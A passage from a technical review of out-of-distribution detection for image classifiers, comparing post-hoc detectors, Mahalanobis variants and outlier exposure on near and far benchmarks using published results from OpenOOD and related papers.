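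They do not think scale solves the problem. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error fell very slowly as models grew and was still above 5% with the largest model. On each of 12 models, the best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap again came from irrelevant features.

It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from broader pretraining data and how much from the outliers being in that data. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that some of the best performers on ImageNet-OOD had pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD is drawn from. These models had much higher AUROC than other strong models, but almost the same accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

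## Do gains on hard test sets go with gains on easy ones?

The comparison is cleanest for post-hoc detectors, because they leave ID accuracy unchanged. Very poor detectors tend to do badly on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Among detectors that people would use, though, the far-OOD score does not predict the near-OOD score well. Many published methods gain several points on far sets while losing a few on near ones.

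### Near and far scores in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues tested detectors published up to 2023. Their results are a dated baseline, but papers from 2026 still copy figures from them. Each cell below gives the near-OOD and then the far-OOD AUROC (%).

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 / 90.73 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 76.02 / 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 75.89 / 89.47 |
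| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 72.08 / 92.68 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 90.64 / 92.96 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 71.10 / 90.18 |
| ReAct | 87.11 / 90.42 | 81.87 / 92.31 | 77.38 / 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.20 / 89.72 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 55.44 / 74.25 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 89.80 / 92.20 | 82.57 / 88.06 | 76.99 / 86.38 |

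On ImageNet-1K, ViM does worse than MSP on the near sets and better on the far sets, as nearest-neighbour distance does. ViM's differences from MSP are 3.9 points on the near sets and 7.5 on the far sets. ReAct and ASH beat MSP on both, but by much less on the near sets (1.4 and 2.2 points) than on the far sets (8.4 and 10.5).

Of the 18 detectors besides MSP in the full ImageNet-1K list, six beat MSP on both the near and far sets, eight beat it only on the far sets, and four lose on both. None beats it only on the near sets. Some margins are tiny (energy trails MSP by 0.13 points on the near sets), and all the figures come from one trained network, so there are no error bars.

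On ImageNet-200, which uses the same outliers with a smaller network and fewer classes, gains on the far sets more often come with losses on the near ones. Only temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before taking the MSP, beats MSP on both groups. Nine detectors, now including ReAct and ASH, beat MSP on the far sets but lose to it on the near ones. ASH scores about one point below MSP on the near sets, a gap well outside the variation between the three training runs.

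The detectors rank differently again on CIFAR-10. ViM and nearest-neighbour distance beat MSP on both the hard and the easy test sets, while ASH, the best detector on ImageNet-1K, scores more than 12 points below MSP on both.

### How ViM, ReAct and ASH compute their scores

All three build on the energy score, so comparing each with energy shows the effect of what it adds.

ViM applies principal component analysis to the training features and keeps the directions of greatest variation. It then measures ‖r(x)‖, the length of the part of a feature vector that lies outside those directions. The classifier gets an imaginary extra class with logit α‖r(x)‖, where the constant α puts this logit on the same scale as the real ones. The softmax probability of the extra class is the OOD score:

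exp(α‖r(x)‖) / (exp(α‖r(x)‖) + Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)))

This probability falls as log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)) − α‖r(x)‖ rises, so ViM ranks inputs by the energy score minus a penalty for unfamiliar feature directions.

The penalty raises far-OOD AUROC by 0.4 to 3.2 points on all four OpenOOD benchmarks. It raises near-OOD AUROC by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by 5.9 on CIFAR-100 and by 3.8 on each of the two ImageNet benchmarks. This may be because a texture photograph activates feature directions that ordinary photographs hardly use, while an unfamiliar kind of dog activates much the same directions as the familiar ones. The penalty would then mostly add noise for near outliers. CIFAR-10 may be an exception because features for only ten classes fill fewer directions, so near outliers can more easily fall outside them.

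ReAct clips every activation in the feature vector at a fixed maximum before computing the energy. Suppose the logit for "dog" is the sum of four activations. A photograph of a dog produces 2, 2, 2 and 2, for a logit of 8, and an outlier produces 0, 0, 0 and 9, for a logit of 9. With a maximum of 3, the dog's logit stays at 8 and the outlier's drops to 3. Clipping helps when outliers' high logits come from a few very large activations. On ImageNet-1K, ReAct improves on energy by 1.5 points on the near sets and 4.2 on the far sets. On CIFAR-10, it does slightly worse than energy on both near and far sets.

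ASH does nearly the reverse. It removes a large share of the activations, smallest first, and simplifies the rest, for example by setting them all to one value that preserves the original total. The score then depends heavily on how strongly an input activates the network overall, so ASH will fail if outliers activate it about as strongly as ID images do, or more.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* supports this reading with experiments that scaled down the feature vectors before computing each score, which removes some or all of the information about overall activation strength. On CIFAR-10, this raised ASH's AUROC, averaged over all test sets, from 77.42% to about 88%. On ImageNet-200, scaling every vector to length one lowered AUROC from 89.29% to 66.41% for ASH and from 87.51% to 64.92% for energy. A detector that relies on overall activation strength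 will therefore do well on ImageNet-200 and badly on CIFAR-10.

### Do near and far scores rise together?

Zhang and colleagues plotted near-OOD against far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K and found the two roughly proportional, with near-OOD scores rising more slowly. They concluded that an improvement on one group of test sets is likely to help on the other.

Their own figures support this only in part. Across the 19 post-hoc detectors with ImageNet-1K results, the correlation between near and far AUROC is 0.90. But without the four detectors whose far AUROC is below 80%, it is −0.08. Leaving out the weakest detectors narrows the range of scores, which by itself lowers a correlation. Still, the narrower range is the one that matters when choosing a detector, since nobody would pick one that does much worse than MSP everywhere.

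The evidence is clearer that progress has been slower on near sets. All six detectors that beat MSP on both groups gained more on the far sets than on the near ones. A lack of room for improvement cannot explain this, because ASH is still 22 points short of a perfect score on the near sets and only 4 points short on the far ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection is harder and that researchers mainly designed and tested their methods on far sets.

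Some signals also grow steadily with distance from the training data, and a detector that captures one of them should gain on both near-OOD and far-OOD sets. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports one such signal, the curvature of the loss, or how sharply the loss bends as the network's weights change. On CIFAR-10, the largest curvature in any direction averaged 203 for ID data, 1,228 for near-OOD data and 3,417 for far-OOD data. On ImageNet-1K, the figures were 702, 1,171 and 1,972. One would expect this ordering if detection gains were shared but smaller on the near sets. Total curvature over all directions hardly distinguished near from far on CIFAR-100 (25,447 against 26,034), though both were more than twice the ID value.

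### A distance designed for hard sets

Relative Mahalanobis distance is an attempt to improve near-OOD detection directly. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, fit one extra Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the class labels. With μ₀ and C₀ as its mean and covariance, and M(x) as the ordinary Mahalanobis score, the new score is

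R(x) = M(x) + (φ(x) − μ₀)ᵀ C₀⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ₀)

R(x) is high when an input is much closer to a class than to the training data as a whole. Up to constants, it is the logarithm of a density ratio like the ideal detector's, with the general Gaussian replacing the unknown density of the outliers. Using relative Mahalanobis distance therefore means assuming that outliers look like the training data as a whole but belong to no particular class. This seems to describe near outliers better than far ones.

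To illustrate the correction, suppose there are two features and two equal-sized classes with means at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and that each feature has a variance of 1 within each class. Over all the data, the first feature has a variance of 26, because the class means differ on it, and the second has a variance of 1.

| Input | Squared distance to closest class | Squared distance to all data | Difference |
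|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), a typical ID image | 0 | 0.96 | −0.96 |
| (2, 0), between the classes | 9 | 0.15 | 8.85 |
| (5, 3), unusual on the second feature | 9 | 9.96 | −0.96 |
| (5, 10), very unusual on the second feature | 100 | 100.96 | −0.96 |

Relative Mahalanobis distance ignores the second feature because that feature does not distinguish the classes. This removes noise when the outlier lies between classes, but it also makes an outlier like (5, 10), which the ordinary distance would catch easily, look exactly like a typical ID image.

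Ren and colleagues tested relative Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, on requests to a virtual assistant that matched none of its known intents, and on DNA sequences. It beat ordinary Mahalanobis distance on these tasks, by up to 15 AUROC points on the DNA sequences. In the OpenOOD v1.5 results, it also beats the ordinary distance on both near and far sets in all four benchmarks, with gains on ImageNet-1K of 21.6 points near and 12.1 far. Its gains over MSP are modest. On the near sets, which Ren and colleagues designed it for, it beats MSP by 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on ImageNet-1K and trails it slightly on the other two benchmarks.

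Later tests found the trade-off expected from the example. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, compared detectors on 44 networks, with ImageNet-1K as ID data and the five OpenOOD test sets as outliers. On their ResNet-50, switching from ordinary to relative Mahalanobis distance lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 75.5% to 64.6% but raised far-OOD FPR95 from 32.2% to 61.2%. Near-OOD FPR95 also fell and far-OOD FPR95 rose on two larger ResNets. Averaged over all 44 networks, the near-OOD rate fell from 62.5% to 58.8% and the far-OOD rate rose by about one point. In OpenOOD v1.5, relative distance had improved results on both groups, but that ResNet-50 was trained differently, and ordinary distance did badly on it to begin with.

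Another approach adjusts the covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that this raised the AUROC of ordinary Mahalanobis distance from 68.78% to 79.83%, averaged over four near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18. The adjustment also improved relative Mahalanobis distance, so it does not simply duplicate the correction that relative distance already makes.

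### Mahalanobis++

Müller and Hein traced why Mahalanobis distance works very well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others with similar accuracy to the length of the feature vectors. If the features in each class followed a Gaussian distribution with the shared covariance, their lengths would vary little. On SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, the lengths varied a lot, both within and between classes. Images with longer feature vectors got higher distances, whether they were ID or OOD.

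To test the effect, they multiplied the outliers' features by a constant and left the ID features unchanged. The detector caught every outlier when the features were twice their original length and accepted every one when they were half that length. It also accepted every outlier when the multiplier was zero, which gave them all the same all-zero feature vector. This may explain why distance-based detection had missed some very easy outliers, such as single-colour images, which tend to produce short feature vectors.

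Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length one, estimates the class means and covariance from the scaled training features, and scores new inputs using their scaled features. Energy does worse with this scaling on ImageNet-200 because it passes the shortened features through a final layer that was trained on full-length ones, which makes the scores bunch together. Mahalanobis++ avoids this mismatch because it fits its means and covariance to the scaled features.

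Across the 44 networks, the change lowered average FPR95 from 62.5% to 52.9% on near sets and by about six points on far sets. Both rates fell on 37 of the networks. Müller and Hein also ran 17 tests with synthetic noise, counting a failure when the detector accepted 10% or more of the images. On SwinV2-B, ordinary Mahalanobis distance failed ten of these tests and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

The table shows four of the networks. Each cell gives near-OOD FPR95, then far-OOD FPR95 (%, lower is better). All but the ResNet-50 are transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K.

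| Network | MSP | Energy | ViM | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.7 / 66.2 | 95.0 / 96.5 | 84.1 / 32.4 | 75.5 / 32.2 | 64.6 / 61.2 | 65.4 / 43.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 56.0 / 35.1 | 43.1 / 30.4 | 63.1 / 17.5 | 69.8 / 22.7 | 61.1 / 20.8 | 46.7 / 13.3 |
| ViT-B (augreg) | 64.4 / 34.5 | 54.3 / 19.9 | 47.9 / 13.0 | 44.6 / 13.0 | 48.3 / 19.1 | 49.0 / 14.5 |
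| EVA02-L | 38.3 / 19.5 | 31.9 / 16.5 | 28.1 / 11.2 | 31.8 / 11.7 | 33.3 / 13.0 | 28.7 / 10.3 |

On ResNet-50, the clearest exception to the shared gains, Mahalanobis++ improves near-OOD detection by 10 points but worsens far-OOD detection by 11. Detection with the ViT-B in the table, trained with the augreg recipe, gets worse on both. Its feature lengths were already close to those expected under the Gaussian model, so scaling them could help little.

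On SwinV2-B, switching from energy to ViM lowers far-OOD FPR95 by 13 points but raises near-OOD FPR95 by 20. Mahalanobis++ beats ViM on the far sets and comes close to energy on the average of the two near sets. It does better than energy on NINCO, where it accepts 31.3% of outliers against 38.3%, but worse on SSB-hard, where it accepts 62.0% against 47.8%. Müller and Hein trust NINCO more because its creators removed images that show ID classes, whereas most OpenOOD test sets still contain some.

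### Transformers, CLIP and DINOv2

The rankings also change with the architecture. Zhang and colleagues repeated their ImageNet-1K tests on two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. The transformers classified about 5% more of the ID images correctly but had no clear advantage in detection. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because researchers designed most post-hoc detectors for convolutional networks.

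One likely reason for ASH's failure is that it removes the lowest activations, which in a transformer can be negative and carry real information. In a ResNet, the final activations are never negative, so a small value means that a feature is absent. A scaling variant of ASH accepted 90.7% of outliers on average over Müller and Hein's 44 networks, barely better than the 95% that random guessing would accept. Architecture doesn't fully explain the failures, since ReAct accepted over 99% of outliers on their ResNet-50, which differs from the OpenOOD one in its training recipe.

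Mahalanobis distance is also sensitive to the choice of convolutional network. In *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the method's AUROC averaged over the ImageNet-1K test sets was 88.32% on a RegNet and 66.44% on a DenseNet. MSP's varied much less, from 88.05% to 79.80%.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two models with much broader pretraining, CLIP and DINOv2, using the same size of vision transformer for each. CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, with no training on ImageNet. It did much better than an ordinary ImageNet classifier on far-OOD sets, but its near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on its features. This classifier beat the ordinary one on both near- and far-OOD sets and in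 ID accuracy. These tests scored images only by MSP and the largest logit, because most other detectors do not work with CLIP's way of classifying.

In a larger study, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and fine-tuned vision transformers to find out which kinds of score suit which networks. They trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They grouped the outlier datasets into near, mid and far by their measured distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space, rather than sorting them by hand.

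On convolutional networks, energy and the largest logit did best on the near sets, but scores based on class prototypes or on the distance to a decision boundary did best as the outliers became more distant. On transformers, no single kind of score did best on the near sets. On the mid and far sets, the best scores were mostly those, such as ViM, that measure how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training data.

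The study uses "near" in an unusual sense, since its outlier datasets consist of scenes, textures and house numbers. OpenOOD counts such images as far from CIFAR, so the study provides little evidence about detecting an unfamiliar animal shown to an animal classifier. Zhang and colleagues also left one of the datasets, a resized collection of scenes called LSUN-resize, out of OpenOOD because obvious image artefacts make the outliers too easy to detect.

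Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these changes to neural collapse, in which training tends to bunch each class's features tightly around their mean and align the means with the classifier's weights. Their convolutional networks had collapsed much more than their transformers, and scores based on prototypes or boundaries did better when the collapse was stronger. They used eight measures of collapse to predict a shortlist of good detectors for a new network, without any outliers. Predictors trained on one convolutional architecture worked well on another, but on 47 ImageNet networks a random shortlist of the same size did almost as well as the predicted one. The best fixed choice on those networks was an entropy score for the near sets and a decision-boundary score for the far sets, so the split between near and far appears at that scale too. Mahalanobis++ was the best of the 21 scores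 tested in 34% of the pairings of network and outlier dataset, compared with 6% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

### Other kinds of data

There is less evidence from outside everyday photographs, but it also suggests that rankings do not transfer. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that feature-based scores lead on OpenMIBOOD, a medical imaging benchmark. They also cite another medical comparison in which no score beat MSP on every source of failure.

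Zhang and colleagues ran a small test on a network that estimates people's ages from face photographs, using textures and scenes as outliers that should be very easy to detect. MSP had an AUROC of 58.35% on textures and 39.73% on scenes, while energy had 45.30% on textures and 63.65% on scenes. Each score did worse than chance on one of the two sets, so the ranking of two detectors can reverse even between far-OOD sets.

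### The best current results

On the ResNet-50 of OpenOOD v1.5, newer detectors have not clearly overtaken ASH. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes FOLD, which measures how sharply the energy curves as the features change. If pᵢ is the softmax probability of class i and wᵢ is its weight vector in the final layer, the curvature works out as

Σᵢ pᵢ‖wᵢ‖² − ‖Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ‖²

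This is the spread of the weight vectors of the classes between which the network divides its probability. The spread should therefore be smaller when those classes are two similar breeds of dog than when they are a dog and a truck. FOLD partly shortens the feature vectors before computing the probabilities, to limit the effect of vector length.

Averaged over the five ImageNet-1K test sets, ASH has an AUROC of 88.71%, and the best version of FOLD, which includes ASH's pruning step, has 88.28%. FOLD is more consistent across benchmarks. Over all four OpenOOD benchmarks, a version of FOLD combined with ReAct averages 87.91%, compared with 86.28% for ReAct alone and 83.80% for ASH. These averages include both near and far sets, but mostly far ones, so a method could have a higher average despite doing worse on the near sets.

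Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, monitor the convolutional layers as well as the final features. Earlier layers might preserve differences that the final features have lost. The method divides each class's training images into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every monitored quantity in each cluster. A new input's score is the number of its values that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting cluster in its predicted class. But using more layers does not always help. On ImageNet-1K, the multi-layer version of Mahalanobis distance scored 49.67% on near sets and 67.52% on far sets, worse than the single-layer version.

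Changing the network has reduced errors more than changing the score. The lowest error rates in the tests by Müller and Hein come from EVA02-L, a large vision transformer with an ID accuracy of 90.1%. On this network, ViM has the lowest near-OOD FPR95, at 28.1%, and Mahalanobis++ has the lowest far-OOD FPR95, at 10.3%. The two detectors are within about one point of each other on both groups. Even MSP, at 38.3% on near-OOD and 19.5% on far-OOD, does better on EVA02-L than any detector they tried on ResNet-50. However, EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of SSB-hard, which may make its near-OOD error look too low.

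## Does training on sample outliers help against other kinds of outlier?

Outlier exposure (OE) trains the network on sample outliers, so the detector doesn't have to rely on ID data alone. In practice, OE helps against many outliers that were not in the training data, although there is a risk that the network learns to detect only the samples it was given. The gain depends heavily on which sample outliers are used, and on larger benchmarks it often disappears or becomes a loss.

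### How outlier exposure works

Hendrycks and colleagues usually start with a trained classifier and train it a little further on a mixture of ordinary labelled images and unlabelled sample outliers. If pᵢ(x) is the softmax probability of class i, y is the correct class of an ID image x, and x′ is a sample outlier, the loss is

L = E_ID[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E_outlier[ −(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ(x′) ]

The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution, which gives each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, and the classifier's output. This cross-entropy is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, which is also when MSP is lowest. A ten-class network that learned this perfectly would have a confidence of 10% on every sample outlier.

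The weight λ sets how much the outliers affect training. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, choosing these values so that classification accuracy would hardly change. They tuned λ on artificial outliers, such as noise and images cut into shuffled patches, and did not use the test outliers.

For one outlier, the derivative of the second term with respect to logit i is pᵢ − 1/K. Gradient descent therefore lowers the logit of any class whose probability is above 1/K and raises the others. Suppose a three-class network assigns logits of 3, 0 and 0 to an outlier, which give probabilities of 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. The derivatives are 0.576, −0.288 and −0.288. If a step with λ = 0.5 and a step size of 1 acted directly on the logits, they would become 2.71, 0.14 and 0.14, and the confidence would fall to 0.867. The logits would still add up to 3, because the derivatives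 add up to zero.

A training step on one outlier changes the network's weights, which also determine the logits of every other image. Training on one outlier can therefore help the network detect a different one, but it can also interfere with ordinary classification.

### The original evidence

Hendrycks and colleagues claimed that OE generalises to unseen outliers if the sample outliers are realistic and diverse. They exposed their CIFAR classifiers to 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. For a text classifier trained on newsgroup posts, exposure to Wikipedia sentences raised the average from 82.7% to 97.7%.

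The best support for the claim comes from test outliers that look nothing like the sample ones. A classifier of house numbers, exposed to the same web pictures, improved from 96.4% to 99.8% on icons and emojis, although there was little room left to improve. The CIFAR-100 classifier had more room, and its results on individual test sets were very uneven (AUROC, %):

| Test outliers | MSP | MSP after OE |
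|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.7 | 95.7 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 71.4 | 86.9 |
| Scenes (Places365) | 74.2 | 86.5 |
| Textures | 73.8 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |

Detection hardly changed on the one near-OOD set. Three of the eight test sets in the CIFAR-100 average consist of artificial images such as noise, and excluding them lowers the average gain from 14.8 points to 10.4. A scene classifier also improved little on near outliers, with its AUROC on scenes from 69 unfamiliar categories rising only from 61.5% to 63.1%.

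Near-OOD detection did improve in two other cases. The CIFAR-10 classifier's score rose from 87.9% to 93.3% on CIFAR-100, and a Tiny ImageNet classifier's score rose from 72.8% to 97.9% on other ImageNet classes. The Tiny ImageNet classifier had trained on outliers from the full ImageNet collection, minus the images in ImageNet-1K, so its sample outliers and test outliers both came from ImageNet.

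Hendrycks and colleagues also looked at what makes a good set of sample outliers. ID images with added noise were useless, because the network memorised the noise pattern. Diversity mattered more than quantity. When they exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to ten classes of CIFAR-100, the average area under the precision-recall curve was 78.5%. Thirty classes raised it to 85.1%, and fifty only to 85.3%. Giving more weight to the most difficult sample outliers improved detection of the hardest test outliers, but made detection of noise and similar images slightly worse.

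OE can also partly correct density models that, when trained on CIFAR-10, assign higher densities to house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images. Hendrycks and colleagues trained such a model further, adding a penalty whenever sample outliers did not have clearly lower densities than ID images. Its AUROC rose from 15.8% to 75.8% on house numbers and from 52.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-100.

### Different sample outliers, different gains

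OpenOOD v1.5 tests OE with other sample outliers. Zhang and colleagues required that the training outliers share no classes with the test outliers, as some had in the first version of the benchmark. They used 597 classes of ImageNet-1K for the two CIFAR benchmarks, and the 800 ImageNet-1K classes outside ImageNet-200 for the ImageNet-200 benchmark. Each cell gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC (%).

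| ID dataset | MSP | OE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03 / 90.73 | 94.82 / 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 88.30 / 81.41 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 84.84 / 89.02 |

On CIFAR-10, OE gains more than five points on both the near and far sets. On CIFAR-100, it gains 8.0 points on the near sets and 3.7 on the far ones, the opposite of the pattern in the original experiments. On ImageNet-200, it gains 1.5 points on the near sets and loses 1.1 on the far ones, a small loss but several times larger than the variation between training runs. MCD, another method that trains on the same outliers, also gains on the near sets of ImageNet-200 (0.3 points) and loses on the far ones (1.2 points).

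Zhang and colleagues attribute the CIFAR-100 result to the resemblance between the sample outliers and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, though their classes differ. If OE detected Tiny ImageNet perfectly, an AUROC of 76.6% on CIFAR-10, the other near-OOD set, would be enough to produce the average of 88.30%. The whole gain could therefore come from Tiny ImageNet, with no improvement on CIFAR-10, where Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost none. Keeping the classes separate does not prevent this, because a network can learn to recognise how pictures from one collection look.

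The gain from OE on the far sets of CIFAR-100 has little practical value, because relative Mahalanobis distance reaches 82.92% and nearest-neighbour distance 82.40% on an ordinary network, without sample outliers or retraining.

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same 597 classes as sample outliers. OE improved detection on most of the test sets, but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They think this is because the digits differ so much from natural photographs. Digits ought to be among the easiest outliers for a classifier of animals and vehicles, so it is a little worrying that OE did not help detect them despite its large average gains.

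### Why the advantage fades on larger benchmarks

In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han found that outlier exposure (OE) was the best training method on small benchmarks but disappointing on large ones. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and 300,000 random web images as sample outliers, OE raised average AUROC from 93.41% to 98.57% over six test sets of scenes, textures or house numbers. On a harder test, in which the network learned some classes of Tiny ImageNet and had to flag the rest, OE lowered AUROC from 79.82% to 78.67%.

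They then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K and on three collections of birds, cars and aircraft. The test outliers were new classes of the same general kind. For the three specialised collections, the "hard" new classes share more visible attributes with the known ones than the "easy" classes do. The sample outliers came from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC-15M, which contains 15 million photographs from Flickr. The table gives AUROC (%) on easy and then hard classes, with the largest logit as the score.

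| ID dataset | Ordinary training | OE with Places | OE with YFCC-15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 80.28 / 75.05 | 82.42 / 75.58 | 79.37 / 72.55 |
| Birds | 88.29 / 79.33 | 79.16 / 73.83 | 75.19 / 70.28 |
| Cars | 94.03 / 82.24 | 91.02 / 78.69 | 84.03 / 71.34 |
| Aircraft | 90.65 / 82.55 | 88.38 / 79.19 | 74.20 / 66.63 |

With scenes as sample outliers, OE helps on ImageNet-1K and hurts on the other six tests. With the Flickr photographs of YFCC-15M, it hurts on all eight, by up to 16 points. This suggests that a large and varied collection is not enough, since YFCC-15M is much broader than a collection of scenes.

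Wang, Vaze and Han argue that OE works when the sample outliers lie close to the test outliers. They measured the average distance in feature space from each test outlier to its nearest sample outliers. AUROC fell as this distance grew, on both small and large benchmarks, and a second measure of the distance between the two datasets gave the same result. They also searched for the nearest neighbours of individual test images among the ID images and sample outliers together. The neighbours were sample outliers for texture and scene photographs shown to the CIFAR-10 network, but often were not for the ImageNet tests.

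The correlation is fairly convincing, but some of the large-scale evidence comes from blurred or redrawn pictures of ImageNet classes, which the full-spectrum rule treats as ID. Distance also explains the lack of a gain better than it explains the nine-point loss on birds. Wang, Vaze and Han suggest that incomplete or biased sample outliers can harm learning. This may be because separating birds from landscapes takes only coarse features, so the extra training does nothing to preserve the fine features that distinguish an unfamiliar species.

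OE also changes which post-hoc detector works best. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with OE, energy averages 98.57% over the six test sets, but clipping the activations with ReAct first reduces this to 84.51%. On the ordinary network, ReAct lowers the average by only about one point. Hendrycks and colleagues found that after training with OE, the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which OE trains directly, detects outliers better than MSP. With Tiny ImageNet as ID data, using it instead of MSP raised average AUROC from 92.18% to 95.45%.

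### Adding a class for everything else

A more direct way to use sample outliers is to give the classifier an extra class for them. A network that tells cats from dogs would have a third output, "other". This removes OE's awkward requirement that the network divide all its probability among the known classes.

Li and colleagues tested this on a very small problem. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and then showed it the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. They measured how similar the classes were by comparing their language-model embeddings. The "other" class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but worked badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They conclude that the method needs training outliers very similar to those it must detect.

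Two classes of outlier are far too few to show how well a diverse set would do. Hendrycks and colleagues had tried a classifier with an extra class, using their much broader sample outliers. OE improved it, but it still detected outliers less well than a normal classifier trained with OE.

### What happens to ID accuracy?

The effect of OE on ID accuracy is usually below one percentage point, and researchers disagree about its direction. Zhang and colleagues found that OE lowers accuracy from 95.06% to 94.63% on CIFAR-10, from 77.25% to 76.84% on CIFAR-100 and from 86.37% to 85.82% on ImageNet-200. Only the ImageNet-200 loss clearly exceeds the variation between runs. Li and colleagues used the OpenOOD code and the same sample outliers, but they describe a significant loss on CIFAR-10. They also found a much larger loss on images with covariate shift. Other methods that train on outliers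 can reduce ID accuracy far more. UDG, for example, reduces it to 68.11% on ImageNet-200.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that brief further training with OE left CIFAR-10 accuracy almost unchanged (94.84% before, 94.73% after), while training from scratch with outliers raised it to 95.74%. In *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), accuracy instead rose slightly with further training, from 95.11% to 95.23%, and fell to 94.88% with training from scratch.

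Wu and colleagues propose three reasons why training on outliers can interfere with classification. They call the first contradictory gradients. Ordinary training raises only the logit of the correct class, but OE raises the logit of every class whose probability is below 1/K. In the three-class example, the outlier's second and third logits rose from 0 to 0.14, although it belongs to neither class. A variant of OE based on the energy score avoids this by lowering all of an outlier's logits. However, it also raises all the logits of ID images, including those of the wrong classes, which ordinary training lowers.

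The second reason is false likelihood. A logit is a poor measure of how typical an input is of a class, because it keeps growing with distance from the decision boundary, as it does on Tajwar and colleagues' first toy dataset. A loss that treats logits as likelihoods therefore pushes some features in unhelpful directions.

The third reason, distribution shift, concerns where the outliers' features move during training. With two classes whose weight vectors in the final layer are w₁ and w₂, the gradient of the OE loss with respect to an outlier's features is proportional to

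(2p₁ − 1)(w₁ − w₂)

The features therefore move towards the boundary until p₁ = 1/2. Suppose the classes sit at −2 and 2 on a line and an outlier starts at 6. On its way to the boundary at 0, it has to pass through the class at 2. While it is there, the network has to make confident predictions for the ID images and an uncertain one for an outlier with nearly identical features.

Wu and colleagues designed a replacement called ICE to avoid all three problems. It swaps the final linear layer for one that measures the Mahalanobis distance to each class centre, and learns the centres and the covariance matrix during training. The loss pulls ID features towards their own class centre and pushes outliers away from the closest centre, so an outlier at 6 would move away from the class at 2.

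ICE had an ID accuracy of 96.38% on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.11% for ordinary training, and 77.74% on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.01%. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, it also detected outliers slightly better than OE. AUROC was 95.13% against 94.79% with CIFAR-100 as outliers, and averaged 99.16% against 98.97% over five far sets. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, average AUROC was again slightly higher than with OE, but the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was worse, at 34.95% against 31.84%.

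Their tests of the separate parts suggest that the first cause, contradictory gradients, matters most for accuracy. Training from scratch with the energy variant gave 94.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Replacing only the final layer, to address false likelihood, lowered this slightly to 93.95%. Switching instead to a loss without contradictory gradients raised it to 95.81%, about three quarters of the way to the result for ICE.

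ICE shows that detection can improve without lowering accuracy, at least on CIFAR. It is less clear whether ICE solves the problem of unfamiliar outliers. All the experiments took their sample outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection with which OE already did well, and the CIFAR-100 results cover only far sets. The birds and aircraft on which OE failed would be a much harder test.

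### Can a network make its own outliers?

Synthetic outliers avoid the need to collect a suitable dataset. Most methods are designed to place them close to the ID data, because a network that learns a tight boundary may also reject anything farther away.

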